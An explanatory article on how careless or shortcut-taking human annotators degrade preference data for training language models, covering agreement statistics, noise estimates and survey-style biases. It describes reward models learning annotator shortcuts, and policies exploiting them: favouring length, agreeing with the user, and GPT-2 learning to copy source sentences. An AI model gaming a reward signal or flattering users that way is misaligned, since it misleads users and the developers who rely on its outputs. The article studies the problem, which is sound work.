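# Low-effort annotators and the reliability of human preference data for training AI systems

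## What a preference label records and why annotators take shortcuts

A preference label records that a person judged one answer to a prompt better than another. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels in bulk and use them to train models to give answers that people like. The people paid to make the judgments, called annotators, usually work through a vendor or an online platform. For each pair of answers, an annotator reads the prompt and picks one. The label is the same whether the annotator guessed after a quick skim or chose after ten minutes of checking.

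Survey researchers have long studied the same problem in people who answer questionnaires. They call it satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the work an accurate answer needs. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that labelling data for AI is similar enough to filling in a web survey for the survey literature to apply. In both cases a person reads a prompt, considers a fixed set of options and clicks on one, and the data are useful only if the click reflects that person's judgment.

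### From a comparison to a trained model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each item of preference data as a prompt, two candidate answers and a label of 0 or 1. Some annotators give more detailed ratings. For early versions of Claude, they marked a point on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, nearly everyone reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The data then no longer shows whether a preference was slight or strong.

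The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. Annotators never supplied scores, only choices, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

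The probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. After many pairs, the scores track whatever features of an answer predict the labels, whether or not the developer had those features in mind.

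In the last stage, the developer trains the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and uses the same pairs to adjust the policy. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, tuning makes preferred responses more probable and dispreferred ones less probable. In both methods, the annotator's judgment enters training only through the label.

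Lambert doubts that a single score can capture what people mean by "better". An annotator's judgment can depend on a response's helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as on the annotator's culture and the screen layout. Preferences also change over time, depend on framing and are sometimes cyclic. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can fit all three choices. Low effort adds to these problems, which would exist even if every annotator worked with perfect care.

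### Where human labels remain in use in late 2026

A program can check a mathematical answer or test a piece of code, so developers no longer need a person for every training signal. Lambert notes that developers can build preference pairs automatically in these domains by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one. They use human preferences for questions with no right answer to check against, such as which of two poems is better or which of two replies is kinder.

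AI laboratories still use human preference data, according to their own documents, which give few details. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". An undated Anthropic notice on model training describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The company also trains its models to follow written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Google (2026), in a July summary of Gemini's training data prepared for European regulators, lists "human-preference data" among the material used after the initial training on text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has the same entry.

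OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, and to interactions with products such as ChatGPT, but does not name preference labels. The system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 lists information that "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is explicit about one use of preferences. The component that decided which model should handle a request learned continuously from several signals, including how often users preferred a response. Nobody paid those users to judge responses, so they were not annotators.

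Evaluation also relies on human comparisons. Lambert reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. The large laboratories do not disclose how many labels they buy or how much weight those labels have in training relative to automatic checks. Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of the process. According to Lambert, a typical contract costs around $500,000 and covers several batches of data, and the buyer discards much of the early batches while still deciding what to ask for.

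### Four steps to an answer

Picking the better of two answers can be divided into steps, though it feels like a single act. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided answering an attitude question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, integrates them into a judgment, and reports it by fitting it to one of the options. People can go back a step, for instance when the options make them reread the question.

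To interpret the task, an annotator has to read the prompt and both answers and work out what the instructions mean by "better". Retrieval means recalling what they know about the subject, although much of the material is on the screen and some of the rest can be looked up. Integration means weighing different kinds of flaws and strengths, such as a factual error in answer A against a vague and evasive answer B. To report the verdict, the annotator clicks a point on a scale. If the scale has no middle point, they have to choose a side even when they judge the answers to be about the same.

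Each step can go wrong even when people are trying. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe retrieval as a kind of sampling that favours what comes to mind most easily, which may not be what matters most, so answers can vary even when the underlying attitude is stable. They also showed that earlier questions can change how people interpret a later one, which is the first step. In one experiment they asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. After a run of neutral questions, 12.5% were in favour. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 27.5% were, apparently because respondents took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. An annotator who is unsure how to interpret a prompt may well be influenced by the previous pair in the same way.

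### Satisficing and its causes

Doing all four steps thoroughly, which the psychologist Jon Krosnick called optimizing, is tiring. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) proposed that when optimizing would take substantial effort, some respondents satisfice, meaning they settle for a satisfactory answer. In weak satisficing, they still retrieve and integrate information, but incompletely or with a bias. In strong satisficing, they skip both steps and report an answer that will seem reasonable.

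Annotators take shortcuts to different degrees. An annotator who reads both answers in full but checks only the first factual claim is close to optimizing. One who reads only the opening paragraph of each is further from it, and one who clicks on the left-hand answer without reading either is furthest. The same person can do all three in one afternoon.

In Krosnick's theory, respondents are more likely to satisfice when the task is harder and when they have less ability or motivation.

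Just reading two 600-word answers takes about five minutes at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, and checking a citation or running code takes longer. The choice is also often close. Liu and colleagues estimated how likely people were to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one in four public preference datasets, and in three of them most pairs had no clear favourite. An even split can come from people with firm and opposite tastes. It can also come from two answers of nearly equal merit, which the annotator has to read most closely to tell apart, even though the effort seems least likely to change anything.

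Ability matters because preference data rests on the premise that judging is much easier than writing. Lambert puts this strongly, claiming that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could produce the better one. This is plausible for a poem or a polite email, but much less so when the better answer is the one with the correct drug dose or the valid proof. An annotator who lacks the knowledge to check these, however willing, can judge only by how the answers look. Annotators also need more ability as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

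Motivation also matters, because the annotator did not ask the question, has no use for the answer and will never learn how the label affected the model. *Satisficing*, an early methods report for the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, links such shortcuts to topics that have little salience or personal importance for the respondent. Tourangeau and Rasinski likewise expected superficial answers wherever interest is low and time is short, as is the case in much paid labelling. Liu and colleagues do not assume bad intent, and they mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary reasons for poor labels. But they think unmonitored annotators will drift into labelling at random to save effort.

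The causes need different responses. Money or a warning may restore a bored expert's attention, but neither will help a conscientious person who cannot follow the proof.

### How labelling differs from a survey

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) lists several limits to the comparison with surveys. A survey asks a fixed set of varied questions, while a labelling job presents similar items one after another, often until the annotator decides to stop. Survey researchers have found that shortcuts become more common as a questionnaire gets longer, and the paper suggests that repetition may make annotators even more prone to them than survey respondents are. Because the work is often open-ended, a fast and careless annotator can also supply a large part of a dataset, whereas a survey respondent contributes only one questionnaire.

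Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, while annotators judge something that other people can also examine. This makes a factual label, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle, easier to check than a survey answer. Preference labels fall between the two, because anyone can read the answers being compared, but the annotator is giving an opinion about which is more helpful.

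Annotators and survey respondents also differ in how they are paid. A survey respondent typically gets nothing or a small fixed sum, so skimming saves time but earns no extra money. Annotators earn by the item or by the hour. If a job pays one dollar a comparison, an annotator who spends six minutes on each pair makes ten dollars an hour, and one who spends a minute makes sixty. Hourly pay removes that reward for speed, but annotators can still work carelessly.

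A survey researcher uses responses to estimate a quantity, such as the share of adults without health insurance. A developer uses preference labels to train a model to predict labels for answers nobody has judged yet, and the model can also learn habits that many annotators share.

There is some direct evidence that survey findings carry over to labelling. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment that randomly assigned annotators to different versions of a screen for marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across five designs. Marking a tweet takes far less effort than comparing two long answers, so the result supports the general argument better than it supports any particular figure for preference data.

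### Random error, systematic bias, reliability and validity

Liu and colleagues point out that a pair of answers typically has no "true label", because different annotators may legitimately prefer different answers. The workable standard is the annotator's own careful judgment, so a label is wrong if the same person would have chosen the other answer after doing all four steps properly.

Wrong labels are systematic bias if they lean towards some feature, such as length, position on the screen or a confident tone, and random error if they favour no particular kind of answer. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random error but not bias.

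Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure, which for a preference label is the quality of the answers as the annotator sees it. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, but the labels measure length instead of quality. Repeating questions makes it easier to catch an annotator who tosses a coin, because that annotator's repeated choices match the earlier ones only half the time.

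### A two-state model of effort

Liu and colleagues put low effort into a simple formula. On each item the annotator is in one of two states. With probability η (the Greek letter eta), the effort rate, the annotator judges with care and chooses answer A with probability p. Otherwise the annotator tosses a fair coin. The chance of a label for A is then

P(A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

In their model, p is the preference of the whole population, and a careful label is a random draw from it. If 90% of careful judgments on a pair would favour A, an annotator who is careful on 80% of items and tosses a coin on the rest chooses A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. At an effort rate of 50%, that probability falls to 0.70. Half of the coin tosses match the label that care would have produced, so the share of wrong labels is (1 − η)/2, where η is the effort rate, or 10% at an effort rate of 80%.

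Subtracting one half from both sides gives P(A) − ½ = η(p − ½), so low effort shrinks every preference towards an even split by the same factor and never reverses one. Effort is hard to detect from the labels alone because full care on a pair that divides people 82 to 18 produces the same frequencies as 80% care on a pair that divides them 90 to 10.

Liu and colleagues' simple model assumes that η is the same for every item, whereas Krosnick's theory implies that it should drop on long and difficult pairs. The model also leaves out weak satisficing, in which an annotator does part of the work. It can't represent biased shortcuts, such as favoring long answers, because it treats low-effort labels as coin flips.

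Replacing the coin with a habit takes one more letter. Let b be the probability that an annotator who is not taking care picks A:

P(A) = ηp + (1 − η)b

A fair coin is the case b = ½. Suppose instead that A is the longer answer and that careless annotators always pick the longer one, so b = 1. If 40% of careful judgments favour A and the effort rate is 80%, the chance of a label for A is 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52. A is therefore expected to get most of the labels despite being the worse answer, and buying more labels from annotators with the same habit makes the wrong result look more certain.

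## Estimating label error from agreement between annotators

A developer can check the quality of preference labels by showing two people the same pairs of answers and counting how often they choose the same answer. This agreement rate is the usual published evidence of label quality. With a few assumptions, it can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong, but it is much less informative about how much effort the annotators made.

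Measuring agreement requires paying more than one annotator to label the same items. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that OpenAI collected one label for most comparisons and used a smaller shared pool to measure agreement. Datasets in which many people judge the same items are rarer, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents one with 2,582 prompts each judged by at least ten people.

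### Published agreement rates

In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts, so two annotators choosing at random would have agreed a quarter of the time. Even the researchers who ran the project agreed only about 60% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the choice to two summaries of a Reddit post and worked more closely with their annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported agreement rates similar to those of Stiennon and colleagues on a much wider range of requests.

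Anthropic's figure from the same period is lower. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the annotators, and calls it poor. The company had selected the annotators by spot-checking their writing, not by how often their choices matched anyone else's. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared the dataset's existing labels with the choices of 50 people recruited online.

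Agreement also depends on how the question is asked and how ties are treated. Annotators in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall verdict. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a trained in-house group and a group hired from the public gave different verdicts on 30% of 209 pairs, but they picked opposite answers on only 4.5%. In the other disagreements, one group saw a difference and the other called it a tie. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), a study of image generation, reports a high agreement rate, but only for pairs on which both annotators made a choice, so it excludes those that either found too close to call.

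The table also includes *TaP* (2025), which checked 300 samples from a method for generating preference data. Two more entries are sets of comparisons made for evaluation. *GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's test of models on professional work, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a test of reward models on legal questions.

| Source | Who was compared | Task | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | Best of four texts | 60% |
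| | Researchers with annotators | Best of four texts | 38% (sentiment), 46% (summaries) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Better of two summaries | 73% |
| | Researchers with annotators | Same | 77% |
| | Annotators with each other | Same | 72–73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened annotators with each other | Answers to varied requests | 73% |
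| | Unscreened annotators with each other | Same | 77% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with annotators | Better of two chatbot replies | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Annotators with each other | More helpful; safer; better overall | 69%; 67%; 62% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | In-house group with public group | Two answers, ties allowed | 70% |
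| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Graduate students with each other | HH-RLHF pairs, "no preference" allowed | 59% |
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | Model answers | Nearly 80% |
| *GDPval* | Professionals with each other | Finished pieces of work | 71% |
| Wu | Online participants with existing labels | HH-RLHF pairs | 56% |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Annotators with each other | Better of two images, ties left out | 84% |
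| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators with each other | Legal answers, with a scoring guide | About 80% |

Most of the two-way agreement rates fall between 60% and 80%, and they have not risen steadily over time. The GDPval figure is the most useful for thinking about effort because its graders worked in the relevant occupation and averaged over an hour per comparison, yet they agreed about as often as OpenAI's annotators did on short summaries in 2020. A rate in the low seventies therefore does not prove that annotators were careless.

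Small differences between rows mean little. LegalRewardBench's check covered 5% of 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Agreement also depends on which pairs are checked, and a developer who measures it on easy pairs will get a higher rate from the same annotators. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates from about 65%, for their least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest.

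### Correcting for chance

Two people tossing coins agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa rescales the agreement rate so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would agree if each used every label as often as they do now but assigned the labels at random. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each picks the left-hand answer 50% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. If each had picked the left-hand answer 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of (0.73 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.16.

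Kappa makes OpenAI's two early projects comparable. If annotators use all options equally, 60% agreement on a four-way choice gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47, and 73% agreement on a two-way choice gives 0.46. The researchers therefore agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but their agreement with hired annotators on summaries improved from a kappa of 0.28 to 0.54.

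Kappa can be misleading when nearly all labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 test items were properly constructed. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. We can't tell from the high raw agreement whether they would agree on a bad item, since they hardly saw any. Preference data seldom has this problem if the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left.

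Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). In the balanced example it is about 1 − 0.27/0.50 = 0.46, the same as kappa. Its advantages are that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and can count a large disagreement on a scale as worse than a small one. Dsouza and Kovatchev obtained an alpha of 0.40 for their students' preferences.

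Some published agreement values are much higher, partly because researchers discarded data on which annotators disagreed. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, added quality checks and kept only the three annotations, out of up to five, that agreed best. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the samples that still showed large disagreement. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filters on direct comparisons and reported 0.890 across 40,476 pairs.

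If five annotators choose between two options at random, at least three will always give the same answer, so keeping the three who agree most would produce perfect agreement even if nobody had read anything. The HelpSteer scales have more points, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. The clearer guidelines may have brought real gains, but the published values do not separate those gains from the effect of filtering. The HelpSteer3 figure is also a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" far less than one between the two extremes, even though the two mild verdicts become opposite labels when a reward model is trained on binary data.

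### From agreement to error

Suppose that each pair has a better answer, meaning the one most careful judges would pick, and that two annotators each find it with probability p, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

Solving for p gives p = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1). At 73% agreement, p is about 0.84, so about 16% of labels are wrong. At 63%, p is about 0.755, so about 24.5% are wrong. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because each disagreement contains one right label and one wrong one. At 73% agreement, disagreements account for 13.5 percentage points of the error, and the rest comes from pairs that both annotators label incorrectly.

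The formula assumes that both annotators are equally accurate, so the estimate of 75.5% applies only if Anthropic's researchers and annotators were equally good, which is doubtful. If two people have accuracies p and q, they agree with probability ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). If the researchers were right 84% of the time, 63% agreement would mean that the annotators were right about 69% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the annotators' accuracy would be only 63%.

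The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs in a dataset are obvious and the other half are so close that everyone guesses, agreement and accuracy are both 75%, but the formula puts accuracy at 85%. Whenever difficulty varies, the formula overestimates annotators' accuracy.

The assumption most relevant to low effort is that annotators' errors are independent, and Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of it. Their annotators matched each other 72% of the time and matched researchers at the same rate. If errors were independent, this implies that everyone was right about 83% of the time, and that a majority vote of three annotators would be right 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time. The actual match rate was 77%, so much of the disagreement in that dataset behaved like independent variation. Differences in taste would also average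 out in a majority vote, so the check can't show that the variation was error.

### Why agreement cannot isolate effort

In this arithmetic a careful annotator with an unusual taste counts as wrong. The two-state model separates unusual taste from carelessness. With an effort rate of η and coin tosses on the remaining items, the agreement rate becomes

agreement = ½ + 2η²(p − ½)²

where p is now the chance that a careful judgment favours the better answer. Effort and p enter only as a product, so different combinations give the same result. Full effort with p = 0.84 produces 73% agreement. So does an effort rate of 80% with p = 0.925, and so does an effort rate of 68% among people who are always right when they try. Coin-tossing spoils none of the labels in the first case, 10% in the second and 16% in the third. An agreement rate of 73% therefore sets a ceiling of 16% on this kind of error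 and no floor. For 63% agreement between equals the ceiling is 24.5%.

Other evidence can narrow the range, though all of it is open to more than one interpretation. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed with one another, but the discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or one may simply have deferred to another. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset. It traced such disagreements to a range of causes, so they shouldn't all be counted as mistakes.

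Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether large disagreements recur on the same pairs of answers. Their students judged each pair twice, once by choosing between the answers and once by rating each answer separately. The overlap between the pairs that had large disagreements in each format was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If firm differences of taste over particular answers caused most of the disagreement, the overlap should have been higher. But with two annotators per pair, chance alone can move many pairs in or out of the large-disagreement group, and the formats may measure slightly different things.

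Asking the same person again rules out differences between people as a source of disagreement, but answers can still change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own preference in only 68% of 75 comparisons after three days.

InstructGPT's figures suggest that ranking annotators by agreement can be misleading. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than those who had passed a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful outputs. The difference may have an innocent explanation, but a manager who looked only at agreement would have preferred the unscreened group.

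### How a shared shortcut raises agreement

Labeling at random always lowers agreement, but a habit that annotators share can raise it. Suppose that careful annotators are right 84% of the time, careless ones always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. At full effort, annotators agree on 73% of pairs. As effort falls, agreement first drops because careful and careless labels often conflict, reaching 66% at an effort rate of 70%. It then rises as more pairs get two careless labels. At an effort rate of 37%, agreement is back at 73%, but only about 63% of labels are right. At 20%, annotators agree on 83% of pairs, but only 57% of labels are right.

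Correcting for chance does not remove agreement that comes from a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If longer answers appear equally often on the left and on the right, the labels stay balanced and kappa rises along with the raw agreement rate. Anthropic found a plausible example in its own data: annotators often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Two annotators will agree if both are impressed by such a link and neither clicks on it. In *TaP*, language models used as annotators agree with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev saw a similar gap and suggested that it may reflect bias and a lack of diversity among the models.

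Two groups of annotators can each be consistent yet differ widely from each other, as *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows. The paper used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model score the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the expert panel's and 0.04 with the crowd panel's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

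Random clicking cannot explain the second figure, because the average correlation between a crowd panel member's scores and those of the rest of the panel was 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd panel and 0.41 for the experts in their first round of scoring, so a developer choosing the panel with higher agreement would have picked the crowd. The model was not too weak to follow the crowd's standard either, since models up to 64 times larger than the smallest one tested did no better at predicting the crowd's scores, and neither did the experts.

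The two panels apparently measured different things. The system that wrote a summary, one of 16, explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores but about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on the news article being summarized. This is a serious defect for preference data, because a label has to reflect the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and those answers share a subject. But the article explained only 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, so much of what the crowd panel agreed on is still unidentified. Narayanan tested summary length, the most obvious shortcut, and found almost no relation to the crowd's scores.

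Narayanan warns against concluding that crowd annotators do poor work. SummEval screened these annotators and paid them an average of $12 an hour. Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts scored the summaries a second time after seeing one another's first scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. The result still undermines the common practice of estimating how noisy a panel is and adjusting for it, because by that estimate both panels were sound.

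### Why estimates of label noise differ so much

Liu and colleagues cite four earlier works for noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a single method on five public datasets and got estimates from 1% to 48%:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
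| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Published estimates of label noise vary partly because they count different things. If each annotator is independently right 84% of the time, 16% of labels are wrong, but two annotators disagree on 27% of pairs. With three annotators per pair, at least one dissents on about 40% of pairs, and with four, on about 50%. Researchers could report any of these figures as the noise in the same dataset.

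Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that compares each recorded label with a trained model's prediction and flags the labels that look implausible. This does not require a second annotator, so it is practical to run on hundreds of thousands of examples. But a flag means that a label is hard to predict from the rest of the data, which can also be true of a careful judgment on an unusual pair.

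The format of the data probably matters too. Pan and colleagues' models score one answer at a time. This suits HelpSteer, where annotators rated answers individually, better than HH-RLHF, where they chose between two. A rejected answer in HH-RLHF may still be better than the chosen answer to another prompt, so a model that scores answers separately has trouble predicting which ones were labeled "chosen". The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how many choices the annotators got wrong.

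Low figures need the same caution. If every annotator picked the longer answer, a model could learn that rule almost perfectly, and the program would flag hardly any labels. If most but not all of them did, the program would tend to flag the labels of the few who had read both answers and preferred the shorter one.

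## Recognising the shortcuts annotators take and the biases they leave

Agreement rates can't reveal a shortcut that most annotators take, so a developer has to know what shortcuts look like. Survey researchers have described several, and most have a counterpart in comparing two answers. Some add only random error, while others bias the labels towards a particular kind of answer.

### Survey shortcuts in a two-answer comparison

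Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, describe survey respondents who choose the first reasonable option, say yes regardless of the question, or give the same response to every question in a grid. Some answer falsely once they learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. The table adds two other familiar shortcuts, midpoint answers and speeding, and shows how each shortcut would probably appear in preference labelling.

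| Shortcut | What a survey respondent does | What an annotator does | Trace in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable option | Picks the first option that seems good enough | Finds the first answer adequate and skims the second | The answer read first wins too often |
| Straightlining | Gives every question in a grid the same response | Clicks the same side on pair after pair, or gives an answer the same score for every quality | Long runs of one side; identical scores for accuracy, tone and safety |
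| Acquiescence | Says yes regardless of content | Accepts the user's premise, the answer's claims or a suggested label | Answers that agree with the user win; few corrections |
| Midpoint answers | Picks the middle of the scale | Clicks "about the same" or "slightly better" without weighing the answers | Many weak preferences that change on a second showing |
| Speeding | Answers faster than anyone could read | Judges by opening lines, length or layout | Short times; surface features predict the choice |
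| Misreporting to avoid work | Says no to escape follow-up questions | Reports no errors, or avoids any rating that requires an explanation | Fewer reports of whatever triggers extra work |

If the screen shows each pair in random order, an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer is in effect choosing at random, which favours no kind of answer. Shuffling doesn't correct habits tied to the content, such as picking the longer answer. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, made the only direct check for position bias among recent studies. It found no significant position preference among its human annotators, while the language model GPT-4o tended to choose the later answer. Individual annotators could still have opposite habits that cancel out in the average.

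Straightlining is harder to catch when annotators give scores. OpenAI's researchers tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They found that if most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, annotators could get past the quality filter with simple strategies.

Weak preferences are less stable than strong ones. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again, they chose the same answer in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Some may have clicked "slightly" to avoid thinking, but a careful person would also use that option for close pairs, where people most easily change their minds.

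### How common the shortcuts are

According to Eckman and colleagues, eye-tracking studies show that survey respondents do not read every option in select-all-that-apply questions. Respondents also tend to skip instructions and rarely open a definition if they think they already understand the term. An annotator who feels sure what "helpful" means may never read the guidelines that define it. Straightlining is most common in grids of questions with the same response options, a format many labelling screens use to collect ratings of several qualities.

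The same patterns appear in simple labelling tasks. In the tweet-labelling experiment of *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators reported more hate speech and more offensive language when each question had its own screen than when both shared one. This is consistent with some people stopping after the first label that fitted. In another experiment, annotators flagged fewer tweets as they went on, but the design made it impossible to tell whether they were tired, bored or applying a new standard. However, annotators do not always take an available shortcut. When researchers offered half of a group a "don't know" option, fewer than 3% chose it.

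The available numbers for preference labels come from quality checks and depend heavily on what each check can detect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) planted answers that a model had written to a different prompt, and annotators rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. This rules out widespread random clicking in their study but is little evidence against weaker shortcuts, because anyone who skims an answer can see that it is about the wrong subject.

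### Summaries that copied their source

In the 2019 OpenAI project, the researchers suspected annotators of a specific shortcut only after training on their labels. They wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to write better summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The main model for each dataset learned from 60,000 choices among four summaries, made by annotators hired through Scale AI. The researchers collected labels throughout training so that annotators kept judging summaries from the latest version of the model, and the reward model kept learning from those judgments.

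The finished models mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Their copying was selective. The Reddit model began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". GPT-2 had also skipped greetings before this training, so the reward model may have taught it only to copy.

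Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries, in 97% and 89% of comparisons, and narrowly preferred them to the trained models' summaries. Another model, trained first on human-written summaries and then on annotators' choices, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Annotators preferred summaries from the model that copied more in 80% and 74% of comparisons.

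Summaries from the models that copied were more often accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset for statements that the source did not support. The copying models were accurate in 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries, compared with 11 and 20 for the model that paraphrased more. Under the annotators' instructions, a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text. The instructions did not mention copying, so an annotator who followed them carefully would often have picked a copied summary.

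The researchers thought accuracy could not be the whole explanation, because annotators preferred copied text even to summaries written by people. They suggested that some annotators mainly checked whether a summary was copied, since this is a quick way to check that it is accurate. The researchers had not noticed or penalised this behaviour during the project, and blamed the speed of the process. Scale mixed in test items on which trusted annotators agreed, but these came from the original model. As training changed the summaries, annotators could in principle tell the test items from the real work. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels.

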